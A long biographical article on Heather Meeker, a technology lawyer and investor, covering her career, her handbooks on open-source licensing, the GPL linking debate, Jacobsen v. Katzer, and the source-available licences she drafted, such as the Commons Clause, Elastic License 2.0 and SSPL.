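# Heather Meeker: open-source licensing lawyer, author and investor

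## Career in law and venture investing

Heather Meeker is a Californian technology lawyer who has advised companies on open-source licences since the late 1990s. These licences are the public terms on which programmers let others use and change their code. Nearly every software company depends on code it did not write and needs to know what the licences permit. Meeker has also written handbooks on the subject, drafted several licences and worked as a partner in OSS Capital, a venture fund for companies that build on open-source software. In 2023 she turned to AI models, with a definition and a licence for "open weights". Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its output, and a developer who publishes them has to decide what others may do with them.

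### What an open-source licence does

Copyright covers a program from the moment someone writes it. Anyone who copies, changes or passes on the program without the owner's permission, called a licence, generally infringes, even if the owner has put the code on a public website. Ordinary commercial licences are agreements with particular customers, usually for a fee, whereas an open-source licence is a standing offer to everybody.

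Permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the copyright notice, so a company may build the code into a product and keep its own source code secret. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes the software, or a version built on it, to use the same licence and supply the source code. The best-known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of Linux. Because this requirement applies only on distribution, a firm can run a modified GPL program on its own servers without sharing the code, but must make the code available to its customers if it ships the program inside a router.

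Richard Stallman, the programmer who began the free software movement in the 1980s, came to define free software by four freedoms, numbered from zero. Freedom Zero is the freedom to run the program for any purpose. The others are the freedoms to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to distribute changed versions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains a similar checklist, the Open Source Definition, and approves licences that meet it. Two of its ten criteria forbid discrimination, one against persons or groups and the other against fields of endeavour. The latter covers business and genetic research, for example, even if the programmer disapproves of them. A licence that makes source code public but bars competitors or weapons makers from using it therefore does not qualify. Such licences are usually called "source-available", and Meeker has helped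 to draft both these and open-source licences.

### From programming to law

Meeker learned to program in 1968, when she was eight, from her father, who worked in a computer lab. The main source for this and her early working life is her account in The Stack Overflow Podcast's *A history of open-source licensing*. One hot summer in college, she took computer science classes because the lab had air conditioning. Best Lawyers' *Heather J. Meeker* lists a 1979 Yale degree in economics. She then wrote application software for minicomputers, decided that programming had no future ("very stupidly probably", she said later) and enrolled in a one-year percussion course in Los Angeles, which she found harder than college or law school. She worked professionally as a drummer and singer and eventually became a band leader who hired better drummers than herself. The sources don't give dates for these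 jobs.

Meeker earned her law degree at Berkeley in 1994 and, according to Avvo's *Heather Janine Meeker*, got her California licence the same year. The next nine years are poorly documented. The first firm on record is Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a large Silicon Valley practice, and her time there is known only from a report of her departure. In *Tomlinson Zisko's IP Group Appeals to Special Counsel*, Rosenblatt (2003) reported that she had moved that April to Tomlinson Zisko, an 18-lawyer firm in Palo Alto.

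By her own account, Meeker was already handling software deals when clients began to ask about Linux in the late 1990s. She told The Stack Overflow Podcast that the GPL was then "the license that nobody understood". There was almost no law to go on, and lawyers have little incentive to take chances, but Meeker was willing to tell clients what she thought the text meant and which choice was probably best. The wording made the licences harder to interpret. The MIT and BSD licences were so casual that other lawyers mistook BSD for copyleft, and the GPL read to her more like a political statement than a licence.

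Meeker argues that businesses could not have adopted open source without outside lawyers willing to approve its use. The claim flatters outside lawyers like her, as she partly concedes, but the mechanism is believable, since someone in a cautious company has to sign off before engineers may use the code. Avvo lists a 2001 article of hers, "Why You Need to Understand Open Source Licenses", which gives her account of an early start some support beyond her own memory.

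In 2004 she moved again, to Greenberg Traurig, one of the largest American law firms. Kinney Recruiting's *Tomlinson Zisko Closes Doors*, a legal recruiter's summary of a press report, credits her with helping to launch the firm's Silicon Valley office. The month the office opened is uncertain. Greenberg Traurig (2004) announced it on 3 March with seven lawyers, and Meeker was not among the six it named, but Kinney Recruiting's *Greenberg Traurig's Growing Silicon Valley Office Adds Corporate Attorney Daniel M. Green* dates the opening to August. She became the office's co-managing shareholder (the firm calls its partners shareholders) and later recruited the two founders of Tomlinson Zisko when their firm closed.

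Her clients in these years included start-ups that used open-source code in their products, public companies releasing their own code, and venture capitalists weighing new business models, according to Porchlight Books' *Heather J Meeker*. Much of the work was compliance. In the Daily Journal's *Heather J. Meeker* (2013), she said that most open-source licences are very easy to obey for a company that only runs a website, but that compliance becomes more complex once the software goes into products. This is because the licence conditions apply when the software is distributed. A company that releases its own code must also establish that it owns everything it plans to release, choose a licence, and consider how the release affects its patents and trademarks.

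Acquisitions made compliance with open-source licences more important. Meeker said on the podcast that technology founders constantly ask, "Can we sell our business?" A careful buyer asks for a list of the open-source components in the target's products and compares each licence with how the company has used the code. If the target has shipped copyleft code inside a closed product, the buyer faces an existing breach and may have to replace the component or publish source code it expected to keep secret. Meeker's tip for young lawyers who want clients to listen is to say, "If you do this, your stock will be worthless."

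Meeker (2014) announced in *My New Law Firm Home* that she would join O'Melveny & Myers on 3 June 2014 as a partner in its mergers and acquisitions group. Lawson (2014), in *O'Melveny Lands Deals Pro For Silicon Valley Office*, described her background in deals for computer and medical-device companies, and LOT Network's *Heather Meeker* also lists clients in communications and educational testing. She stayed about eight years. O'Melveny (2022) reported her retirement as a partner but did not give the month. The firm also credited her with model policies for responsible AI and advice on intellectual property and contracts in machine learning, work that preceded her proposals on open weights.

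Meeker continued to practice law after retiring from O'Melveny. She was a founder of Technology Law Partners, now Tech Law Partners LLP, a technology transactions firm where she is still a partner. Chambers, which ranks lawyers partly on interviews with clients, places her in the second band for technology law in California and quotes one source calling her "one of the luminaries on open-source software licensing".

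Meeker taught as an adjunct professor at Berkeley's law school while she worked at Greenberg Traurig. The American Law Institute's *Heather J. Meeker* lists her as an elected member, and Avvo dates her membership from 2006. The institute is a body of judges, practitioners and scholars whose summaries of American law influence courts. She has advised on its principles for software contracts and its restatement of copyright law. According to Stanford Law School's *Heather Meeker*, she also sits on the boards of IEEE-ISTO, which houses industry standards groups, and the StarkNet Foundation, which supports a blockchain network.

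### OSS Capital

On 2 October 2018, while still at O'Melveny, Meeker (2018) announced in *OSS Capital* the launch of a venture fund for commercial open source, meaning businesses built on an open-source project. She said that she would join it as "Portfolio Partner" and keep her law practice. The fund's founder, Joseph Jacks, had approached her. She told The Stack Overflow Podcast that her first reaction was, "What do you want me for? I'm just a lawyer." She then realised that she was already spending much of her time on clients' strategy, and she was a little burnt out on legal work.

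On the Changelog podcast that same month, Jacks explained his reasons for a specialist fund. He thought open-source companies differed from closed-source ones in almost every way, and that investors had not built a firm around them because they had missed the difference. He estimated that such a company took roughly eight to ten years to grow large enough to go public. Several had just done well on the public markets in 2018, and he saw this as a tipping point.

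Meeker is useful to such a fund because of Freedom Zero, which lets anyone use the software for any purpose. A rival may therefore use it to compete with the company that wrote it, and she points out that even copyleft does not prevent this. The founders must find something else to sell. "Customers don't buy source code," she says; they buy products or services, such as hardware, a hosted version of the software, or an enterprise edition with extra features. She compares founders who skip this step to the gnomes in *South Park*, whose business plan goes from collecting underpants to profit with a question mark in between. The plan should include the licence from the start because outside contributors normally keep the copyright in what they add, which makes the licence hard to change later. A seed-stage fund can raise the matter while the licence is easier to change.

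According to OSS Capital's website, *OSSC for an open future*, as of October 2024, the biggest open-source companies of the previous decade raised more than $300 million in venture money on average before reaching $100 million in annual revenue. OSS Capital wanted to show that companies could reach that revenue with 30 to 50 per cent as much funding. It gives no calculation for either figure. Its portfolio included the social network Bluesky, the scheduling company Cal.com and several AI developers, among them Stability AI, Liquid AI and Nous Research. All three have published model weights. When Meeker later argued for open models, her fund had money in companies that release them.

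The fund's size is unclear. Investor directories give conflicting figures, none of which deserves much trust. VCBeast's *OSS Capital* lists $125 million under management, F4 Fund lists $150 million, and Startup Intros' *OSS Capital L.P* lists about $200 million raised. VCBeast also counts GitLab and Snyk among the investments, but neither appears in the portfolio on OSS Capital's own site.

Sources also differ on Meeker's position in the fund. She began as portfolio partner, and in 2021 Stanford Law School's *Heather Meeker*, a speaker's biography, called her "Founding Portfolio Partner". The Stack Overflow Podcast called her "General Partner", as did PLI's *Heather J. Meeker*, a legal training provider's biography from about 2022 or 2023. By 2024 Stanford Law School listed her as an adviser, yet in October of that year OSS Capital's site still listed her as "Founding Partner". The difference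 matters somewhat because general partners usually run a venture fund and are accountable to its investors, whereas a portfolio partner helps companies that the fund has backed. Altss' *OSS Capital*, another directory that calls for the same caution, describes Jacks as making the investment decisions and consulting Meeker on licensing and intellectual property. That fits her own description of the job better than "general partner" does.

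### Chinstrap Community

In February 2025 Meeker and Sabir Ibrahim, another lawyer specialising in open-source licences and business strategy, announced Chinstrap Community, a resource centre for founders of commercial open-source companies and their investors. It teaches much of what she had been telling clients individually. In May 2026 Ibrahim invited applications for the fourth round of a free five-week online course that he and Meeker teach (Ibrahim 2026, *Free Workshop*). The course covers making money from open-source projects, choosing a licence, managing a brand, working with contributors and going to market. Chinstrap also works through partners. Intersect's *Chinstrap Community* describes free consultations and joint workshops for projects around the Cardano blockchain, and advice on Intersect's own licensing policies.

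The same month, Meeker announced Cossmology, a directory of more than 1,000 companies that lists their key people, core projects and funding history, with a weekly newsletter. Meeker (2026) explained in *Announcing COSSmology* that it was meant to give founders and investors the central source of data on the field that they lacked. Ibrahim built the platform, and the two have mirrored much of the data on the code-sharing site GitHub.

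Meeker still invests. In the autumn of 2026 she published a blog post, *Puter's "Everything" Project Changes Everything*, praising Puter as the future of the software business. The company had just released 50 office and other applications under the MIT licence. She discloses at the end of the post that she is an investor in Puter and "not objective" about it, but does not say whether she holds the stake personally or through a fund.

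## Books on open-source licensing

Meeker writes her handbooks for people who must decide whether a company may use a piece of open-source code. Wiley published the earliest, *The Open Source Alternative*, a 285-page guide for lawyers and businesspeople, in February 2008. In the preface (available on Safari Books Online), she recalls that clients who faced a release deadline and had tested, free code available tended to ignore cautious advice. She couldn't eliminate the risks, so she had to learn to manage them. The book covers audits, company policies and acquisitions as well as the licences themselves. It also includes an update on version 3 of the GPL, which Stallman's organisation, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), had released in June 2007.

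Two years later, the American Bar Association's science and technology law section published the third edition of *Technology Licensing*, a broader handbook for practising lawyers edited by Meeker (2010). The book later reappeared as a primer. Meeker has also chaired the section, according to Avvo.

Her main work is *Open (Source) for Business*, which she self-publishes through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing. The first edition came out in 2015 and the third in March 2020. Kyle Mitchell, another licensing lawyer, welcomed the third as a new edition of an "oft-recommended book" in his blog post *Open Source for Business 3* (2020). The fourth is now current. It probably came out between October 2023 and early 2025, because her biography on the Sustain podcast's site, written after her next book, still gives the third as the latest, and her web page for the book, *Open (Source) for Business*,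 lists legal developments since the fourth, starting in January 2025. She identifies the fourth edition by its red cover but does not list what she changed. The third has 22 chapters, including one on commercial open source, source-available licences and "ethos licensing", but none on AI.

In the third edition of her book, Meeker (2020) describes keeping source code secret as a newer practice than sharing it. She recalls that when she was a programmer in the 1980s, business software always came with its source code, and she could hardly believe it when she saw an accounting program on sale in a shop. The book is also for engineers and managers "who want to understand what their lawyers are telling them", and it explains what careful companies do where the law gives no answer.

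She has not put the book under an open licence because she fears that others would change and misrepresent it. She gives a free electronic copy to anyone who joins her mailing list.

In *From Project to Profit*, Meeker (2023) turned from companies that use open source to developers who want to make a living from it. She announced the book on 9 October 2023. According to The Business of Open Source's *From Project to Profit with Heather Meeker*, she advises founders to treat the open-source project and the commercial product as two separate products. A founder who sees the project as a loss leader, given away to bring later sales, has the wrong incentives. The project and the product are often complementary, meaning that demand for one raises demand for the other. In Sustain's *Heather Meeker on her latest book, "From Project to Profit"*, she said that a business could create "a ton of value"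 with open-source projects and "never take it private". Her children's book, *Open Source for Babies*, followed in 2026.

### A worked example

In *Open (Source) for Business*, Meeker explains the GPL with a calendar program. The program needs the current time, so it calls a routine in a library, a collection of ready-made code that many programs can share. A company might sell this calendar and keep its own source code secret, while using a library it got from somebody else.

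The company must first know that the library is there. In Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, Meeker called open source "the ultimate shadow IT", meaning software that staff use without approval, and said that scanning tools were only as good as the engineers' willingness to work with them. She advises against outright bans because people work around them. When colleagues want engineers to write all their code from scratch, she points out that lawyers don't write every indemnity clause that way. She now gives companies much the same advice about their employees' use of AI, which is to have a policy and make clear which tools people may use.

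The licence is the next consideration. If it is permissive, the company has to do little more than keep the notices. The Lesser GPL (LGPL), a weaker copyleft licence meant for libraries, lets the company keep the calendar closed under certain conditions. Most companies meet these through dynamic linking, in which the program loads the library from a separate file when it runs, so that customers can substitute a changed version. A company that uses static linking, which copies the library into the program file, must also supply its program in a form that customers can relink to a modified library. In both cases, its contract with customers must allow reverse engineering to debug such changes, and Meeker warns that most standard contracts forbid it.

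The full GPL has no such allowance for closed programs. Its conditions apply only on distribution, a term that the American copyright statute does not define. Meeker takes it to mean giving a tangible copy to another person and works through the situations that her clients ask about:

| What the company does with the code | Is it distribution under GPL 2, in Meeker's view? |
|---|---|
| Gives copies to employees | No: the company and its staff are one legal person |
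| Lets customers use it over the internet | No, except for any part that runs in the customer's browser or phone |
| Uploads it to a rented cloud server | Probably not, because the company keeps control of the copy |
| Gives it to a small consulting firm | Probably, though a suitable written agreement supports a contrary argument |
| Gives it to a wholly owned subsidiary | There is a good argument that it is not |
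| Gives it to an affiliate in which it holds a minority stake | A serious risk |
| Installs it on a customer's own servers | Likely yes |

The last case often surprises companies that run their software only as an online service. A hospital or bank may insist on its own copy for security reasons, and the sales staff see that as a technical detail. If the company has relied on never distributing its software, it may have mixed GPL code with its own so thoroughly that it can't deliver a compliant product in a reasonable time.

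The calendar company sells copies, which clearly counts as distribution. Its obligations depend on how it has combined the library with its own code. If the two are separate works and it ships both, it must pass on the GPL and its notices with the library and make the library's source code available, including any changes. It can keep its own code secret. If they form one work, GPL 2 requires the company to license the whole under the GPL at no charge and supply all the source code, along with the scripts for building and installing the program. A company that can't accept this has to replace the library or get the copyright owner's permission to use it on other terms.

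### The linking dispute

Meeker uses the term "border dispute" for the question of where one work ends and the next begins under the GPL. The copyleft condition in GPL 2 applies to any "work based on the Program" but not to the "mere aggregation" of separate programs on one disk. She considers "work based on the Program" irretrievably vague. She once drew a Venn diagram of the licence's definitions, and the code the licence covers overlapped with the code it excludes.

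Meeker thinks American copyright law favours the calendar company. The calendar shares only an interface with the library, meaning the names and formats it must use to call the routine. Copyright protects expression but not function, and she thinks interfaces are probably functional. She relies mainly on *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), in which an appeals court held that a spreadsheet's menu structure was a method of operation that copyright did not protect. If the calendar contains none of the library's protected expression, it is not a derivative work, the legal term for a new work based on an older one. The two together would be a collective work, like an anthology, and she thinks this is true of both static and dynamic linking.

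Meeker warned in 2020 that the law was "very unsettled" because *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over copying software interfaces, was still on appeal. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that Google's copying was fair use, without deciding whether copyright protects interfaces.

Her argument is strongest in the situation she starts from, where the company ships only the calendar and customers already have the library. A company that also ships the library is copying someone else's work and needs the licence to do so. The stated intent of GPL 2 is to control "derivative or collective works based on the Program", so showing that the combination is a collective work doesn't by itself free the calendar's code from the GPL.

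The FSF, by contrast, holds that linking of either kind makes the calendar and the library a single program, so the company must release the calendar under the GPL or a compatible licence. Its test is how closely the parts work together when they run. Parts that call each other's functions and share memory belong to one program. Programs that exchange messages through the operating system's standard channels are normally separate, but may count as one if they pass complex internal data back and forth.

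Linus Torvalds, who wrote the first version of Linux, takes a position between the two. He treats a module written for the Linux kernel as a derivative work by default, but makes an exception for code that existed independently of Linux and needs only standard interfaces.

Meeker tells companies to take the FSF's position as their baseline, because they have to ship products while the legal question is open and can estimate the risk that somebody will object. The copyright owner's opinion matters most, and if the owner has publicly accepted linking to closed programs, the problem disappears. Otherwise she recommends a simple, well-documented interface between GPL code and closed code, partly because fewer people are likely to complain about one. Following the FSF's position is sensible for a cautious company, but it means accepting a rule that she thinks American law probably does not impose.

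Courts have done little to settle the matter. A Linux contributor sued VMware, a maker of virtualisation software, in Germany, but the suit failed on procedural grounds in 2016. On her page for the book, Meeker lists a later injunction from a Berlin court against a company that had distributed a competitor's open-source security scanner. The company had linked its own tests to GPL libraries with an "#include" command, which inserts the text of one file into another, and the court classified the result as a derivative work. The ruling goes against her reading, but it is weak authority because the defendant accepted the injunction and the court barely explained its view of linking. Meeker commented that the licensing scheme "makes no sense in the first place".

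### Breach and *Jacobsen v. Katzer*

Suppose now that the GPL did cover the calendar and the company has already sold it with its code closed. Meeker explained in *Open Source and the Legend of Linksys* (2005) that such violations usually come to light when "somebody rats on you", most often a competitor or a disgruntled employee.

Engineers fear that the GPL then "infects" the calendar and turns it into GPL software. Meeker has campaigned against this idea for years and thinks a software bug is a better comparison than a virus. The company has broken a licence by combining code under two sets of terms that it can't satisfy together. The library's owner may sue for copyright infringement and obtain money and an order to stop using the library. An owner who registered the copyright in time can claim $750 to $30,000 per work without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was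 wilful. Meeker thinks no American court would order the company to publish its own source code, though the company may choose to do so to resolve the dispute.

All this assumes that breaking an open-source licence infringes copyright, which depends on whether the broken term is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who fails to meet it has no licence and infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise made alongside the permission, and breaking it normally leads only to compensation for financial loss. As hoviblog (2008) pointed out, such a loss is almost impossible to prove when the owner gives the software away.

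*Jacobsen v. Katzer* tested whether an open-source licence could be enforced under copyright law. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of hobbyists who wrote free software for controlling model trains and released it under the Artistic License, an early open-source licence. Matthew Katzer sold a commercial rival that included some of their files without the credit the licence required. In 2007 a federal district court in California refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction. According to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* (2008), the court considered the licence "intentionally broad" and saw at most a breach of contract.

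The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit unanimously disagreed on 13 August 2008. IP-Watch's *US Court Finds Open Source Licences Enforceable* (2008) reported that the decision depended on the words "provided that" in the licence, which let anyone copy and change the software provided that they met certain requirements. The judges read this as a condition. Katzer had not met it, so he had no permission to copy. Owners of free software could now seek copyright remedies, including injunctions, without first showing what the breach had cost them in sales.

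"Free Software Licensing is Vindicated-By a Patent Court", which Avvo lists as Meeker's article for the State Bar of California that year, evidently refers to this ruling. The Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals, and it had this case because the dispute began when Katzer demanded more than $200,000 in patent licence fees and Jacobsen sued to have the patent declared invalid. Meeker's later account of the GPL in *Open (Source) for Business* also treats the licence as a conditional permission, but she doesn't accept the slogan that an open-source licence is "not a contract". It can be both a licence and a contract, depending on what the parties did, and owners often sue for breach of contract too.

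After the ruling, the case returned to the district court, where the judge again refused a preliminary injunction in January 2009 because Jacobsen had not shown any specific harm. That December the court found that Katzer had infringed, as Goodwin's *Jacobsen v. Katzer Open Source Licensor Prevails on Summary Judgment Motions* (2010) reported. The two settled in February 2010. Katzer paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on copying the project's code.

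## Drafting licences for companies competing with cloud providers

Meeker has also helped to write licences. PLI lists her on the core drafting team for the Mozilla Public License 2.0 (MPL), an open-source licence released in 2012 by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The MPL's copyleft applies file by file, so its boundary, which causes so much argument under the GPL, is the edge of a file. If the calendar company from her handbook ships a library under the MPL, it must make the source code of the library's files available, including any it has changed, but it can keep the calendar's own files secret, even if it combines everything into one program.

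The clients who came to her in 2018 had a problem that neither the MPL nor the GPL could solve. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) run software on their own machines and charge customers to use it over the internet. Because the customers never receive a copy, the provider has no obligations under the GPL.

On the Changelog podcast in 2021, Meeker explained how cloud computing undermined an older business model. MySQL had released its database under a version of the GPL and sold a separate commercial licence to companies that didn't want to comply. That worked less well once customers ran their software in the cloud, because the GPL imposed no obligations there that they would pay to avoid. The Affero GPL (AGPL), which dates from 2007, extends copyleft to network use, but it only requires cloud providers to share source code, and only if they have modified the program. In Flagsmith's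 *OSS Capital Interview*, Meeker said that no open-source licence would "effectively prohibit" a cloud provider from charging for somebody else's program.

Some doubted that the developers needed protection. Adam Jacob, co-founder of the software company Chef, argued on Changelog that cloud providers bring in far more new users than they take away, and that a developer should be able to outsell a generic version of its own product. The search company Elastic had gone public despite competing with Amazon the whole time. Meeker finds the story of a little company against Amazon too simple, since some of her clients were not little. She attributes the lost sales largely to convenience, because a customer who already buys from a cloud provider only has to tick one more box.

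### The Commons Clause

Salil Deshpande, a managing director at Bain Capital Ventures, organised the first joint response. According to *Tragedy of the Commons Clause* (2018), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, he gathered chief executives or lawyers from two dozen open-source companies to discuss what to do about Amazon. Mitchell recounts in *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause* that the companies pooled their resources and hired Meeker to write terms they could all use. FOSSA, which sells licence compliance tools, promoted the resulting Commons Clause. It became widely known in August 2018, when Redis Labs, the main developer of the Redis database, applied it to several add-on modules but kept the database itself under the permissive BSD licence.

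The Commons Clause is three paragraphs long and is added to an existing licence. The companies had started from different licences, and a single add-on saved Meeker from writing a new version of each. The underlying licence, such as Apache 2.0, grants its usual permissions, but the clause removes the right to "Sell" the software. Selling means providing it to third parties, "for a fee or other consideration", in a service or product that gets its value "entirely or substantially, from the functionality of the Software". The definition expressly includes fees for hosting, consulting and support. Anyone who sells the software anyway infringes copyright, as Katzer did in the model-train case.

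A retailer may run one of these modules, RedisGraph, on its own servers to keep track of its products. Apache 2.0 allows this, and the clause doesn't change that, because the retailer isn't supplying RedisGraph to anybody. Apache 2.0 alone would also let a hosting company charge customers for access to RedisGraph, but the clause forbids it. The ban applies even if the company renames the module. The FAQ on the Commons Clause website gives the example of a firm that sells it as an online service called "ElastiGraph". A firm that builds RedisGraph into a larger application may sell the application, provided that it adds substantial value of its own.

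If the retailer now pays the hosting company to run RedisGraph for it, the hosting company infringes, even though the software and its purpose are the same. Updegrove (2018), in *The Commons Clause*, considered this one of the clause's odd results. RedMonk asked about departments that bill each other for internal services. The clause should allow these charges within a single company because no third party is involved, but a separately incorporated subsidiary might count as a third party.

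The new terms were looser than the old for some users. Redis Labs had previously released the modules under the AGPL, which would have required the retailer to share its changes if it offered a modified version over a network. The new terms removed that requirement.

Limits on use are also hard to enforce because American copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the additional copy needed to run it on a machine. Software vendors therefore usually make customers click to accept a contract before they can use a program. Meeker (2018) argued in *Source Available Scorecard*, a blog post she later updated, that a source-available licence could do without that step. The statutory exception covers only one machine, and running software in the cloud can take thousands of copies, so anyone working at that scale needs a licence and has to accept its terms.

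### Objections and replies

Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and then a board member of the OSI, objected to the name "Commons Clause" at a Columbia Law School panel in November 2018. He said that it suggested Creative Commons, the well-known set of licences for sharing text and images. He also feared that developers would see a trusted licence and miss the restriction attached to it. He recalled that Redis Labs' website had for some time described the modules as under OSI-approved licences. Meeker replied, according to the Software Freedom Law Center's *Transcript* (2018), that similar initials did not make a name misleading and that the company had said early on in its announcement that this was not open source. She had not seen the page Fontana described. When the moderator called the clause camouflaged proprietary licensing, Meeker agreed that it was proprietary but denied that it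 was camouflaged.

Meeker agrees with her critics about the label "open source". She tells clients and portfolio companies never to use it for software unless the software has a classic open-source licence, such as one the OSI has approved. Her test is Freedom Zero, which every source-available licence violates. She told Flagsmith that a company that misuses the term will find its product launch derailed by a philosophical debate it has already lost. Any restriction on use also forces a company that runs the software to track how its staff use it, which open-source software doesn't require.

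The clause's wording was harder to defend. Updegrove, a lawyer who writes about technology standards, saw no clear threshold for "substantially" and asked how anyone could measure the value of one function against another. He expected vendors, hosts and consultants to be wary of any product that contained a meaningful amount of such code, the same sort of caution that the clause's promoters had criticised the AGPL for causing. Their FAQ defines "substantially" as "for the most part" and gives renaming a product as an example of an insubstantial change. That settles the ElastiGraph case but not the many products in which a database provides half the functionality. The FAQ also allows consulting services, but the clause expressly names consulting fees, so a consultant would have to rely on a website for an exception to the licence.

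Contributors and users objected for different reasons. Edge (2018) reported in *Redis modules and the Commons Clause* that Redis Labs could relicense outside work because it had a contributor agreement for at least some of it. Karen Copenhaver, outside counsel to the Linux Foundation, told the Columbia panel that lawyers should respect what developers expected when they built these shared resources. Jim Wright of Oracle had told his engineers to check every Redis module in every release for the clause. In a blog post, *The Commons Clause will destroy open source*, the programmer DeVault (2018) called the clause one of the greatest threats to open source he had seen, though he sympathised with developers who couldn't earn money from their work.

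Meeker's main reply was that the companies would otherwise close their code. If she could not preserve all the freedoms, she wanted to preserve some, including access to the source. The change also applied only to future releases, so anyone could keep using and developing the older versions. This is a fair defence of the company's decision, but it doesn't resolve the objection of somebody who did unpaid work on the project because it was open source.

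Linux distributions, which assemble software for users, could no longer treat the modules as open source, and Fedora bars anything under the Commons Clause. Combining the clause with the AGPL caused a separate legal problem, because the AGPL lets recipients of a program remove "further restrictions" from its licence. Neo4j, another database company, had added the clause to the AGPL for its enterprise edition. The developers of a fork, an independent version built from the same code, removed the clause and offered the program under the plain AGPL. A trial court ruled against them, holding that the right to remove restrictions does not apply to those added by the original licensor, as the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* explains.

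Redis Labs dropped the Commons Clause in 2019 because of the confusion and moved its modules to its own Redis Source Available License. Meeker later wrote that few projects still used the clause, and she treats it mainly as the start of a trend.

### PolyForm and Elastic License 2.0

In 2019 Meeker helped start the PolyForm Project, a set of standard source-available licences in plain language. She had told the Columbia panel that proprietary licences were harder to review than open-source ones because each was different and nobody discussed them publicly. Each licence in the set is complete in itself and allows a particular kind of use, such as non-commercial use, a free trial, or any use that doesn't compete with the developer. PLI lists her on the project's core drafting team.

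PolyForm corrects the fault Fontana complained of, because it is not built on an open-source licence, but it can do less about vagueness. Meeker had warned the panel that "non-commercial" was extremely hard to define, and that naming the competitors instead would not work for long because companies merge and change. Work on the wording continues, and Mitchell has published a draft second version of the non-commercial licence in */dev/lawyer*.

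Meeker was the primary drafter of the Elastic License 2.0, which Elastic released on 3 February 2021. Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch and Kibana, a program for displaying data. The licence grants broad rights to use, change and pass on the software, but users may not offer it to third parties as a hosted or managed service, get round its licence keys, or remove its copyright and other notices.

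The Elastic License's hosting ban applies if the service gives its users "any substantial set of the features or functionality" of the software, according to Elastic. The test still includes the word "substantial", but it is easier to apply than the Commons Clause test because a lawyer only has to look at what customers can do with the service, rather than work out where a product's value comes from.

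For the retailer and the hosting company, the result is the same under the Elastic License as under the Commons Clause. But a consultant can charge for support under the Elastic License, which the Commons Clause appeared to restrict. A volunteer group that hosts the program for others and gets nothing in return is worse off, because the new ban applies even when there is no fee. The Elastic License is clearer than the Commons Clause and doesn't use the name of an open-source licence, but no wording could have satisfied contributors who objected to the restriction itself.

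### MongoDB, Redis Labs and Confluent

Business Insider's *INTRODUCING*, a 2019 list of ten people changing the technology industry, credited Meeker with helping MongoDB create its new licence. The summary of another profile, on the website TechFeed, added Redis Labs and Confluent to the companies she had helped. The evidence of her involvement is stronger for some of the three companies than for others.

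Meeker told Changelog that it was "fair to say that I led the drafting" of MongoDB's Server Side Public License (SSPL), with help from the company's lawyers and business staff. MongoDB replaced the AGPL with the SSPL in October 2018. The SSPL is a copyleft licence that lets a company offer MongoDB's database as a service if it publishes the code it uses to provide that service, including its programs for management, monitoring and backup.

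The hosting company that the Commons Clause shut out could therefore sell MongoDB if it gave away its own tools. Mitchell doubts that anyone expects AWS to do this, but thinks a smaller rival might. The company behind MongoDB began as 10gen, a start-up that tried to build a fully open-source cloud, and he points out that the SSPL would let such a company use the database for free.

MongoDB asked the OSI to approve the SSPL and withdrew the request after a long dispute. Meeker said that she had written the licence to fit the Open Source Definition, but that people in the debate wanted more than the written criteria. RedMonk (2025) blames both a flawed review process and the nature of the licence, and quotes the criterion that a licence must not restrict other software distributed along with the program. Read literally, this criterion concerns programs shipped together, so Meeker can argue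 that the SSPL meets it, but the licence does impose terms on separate programs.

Vicky Brasseur, an open-source strategist, feared that the SSPL might require a hosting company to publish everything "down to the bare metal". Meeker called this an oversimplification but did not explain where the duty to publish ended. She defended the licence more broadly as "half a loaf", arguing that most companies would otherwise choose licences that forbid hosting outright.

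In Redis Labs' case, it is equally clear that she wrote the Commons Clause. She has also said that she advised several clients on adopting it and drafted source-available licences for clients, but she did not name them, so it is uncertain whether she wrote the licence that replaced it at Redis Labs in 2019. The profile's summary is the only direct evidence that she drafted a licence for Confluent, which sells software based on the data-streaming system Kafka. In December 2018 Confluent moved some of its own components from Apache 2.0 to a licence that lets customers build KSQL, its query tool, into an online product but not sell KSQL itself as a service. Confluent calls the licence "source-available", the term Meeker recommends.

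### Relicensing and forks

In RedMonk's view, each change of licence made the next one easier, as companies grew used to attracting users with open source and then restricting it. In January 2021 Elastic announced that it would move Elasticsearch and Kibana from Apache 2.0 to a choice between the SSPL and its own licence. In 2023 HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tool Terraform, switched to the Business Source License, which MariaDB created. In March 2024 Redis, formerly Redis Labs, put its core database under the SSPL and its own source-available licence, although it had promised in 2018 that the core "always will remain" under BSD. Meeker wrote two of the licences these companies used, but there is no sign that she advised HashiCorp or took part in Redis's 2024 decision.

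All three licence changes led to forks. AWS started OpenSearch from the last Apache version of Elasticsearch, and other developers created OpenTofu from Terraform and Valkey from Redis. In *Freeriding and Rebellion*, Foster and Germonprez (2026) analysed the communities' online activity in the three cases. They found that companies justified changing the rules suddenly and unilaterally by accusing others of freeriding, meaning profiting from the software without contributing. Other project members then rebelled and moved their work elsewhere. The cases show why a licence aimed at a cloud provider can also drive away contributors, but since all three led to forks, they can't show how often relicensing causes one.

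At Redis, some of the freeriders were also contributors. One of the project's maintainers, an Amazon engineer named Olson, had spent about two years getting encrypted connections into the database. She was angry at losing her role, according to DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license*, and helped to found Valkey. Redis lost most of its outside contributors within a year. The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* reported that by May 2025 Valkey had more than 700 contributors and the support of AWS, Google and Oracle.

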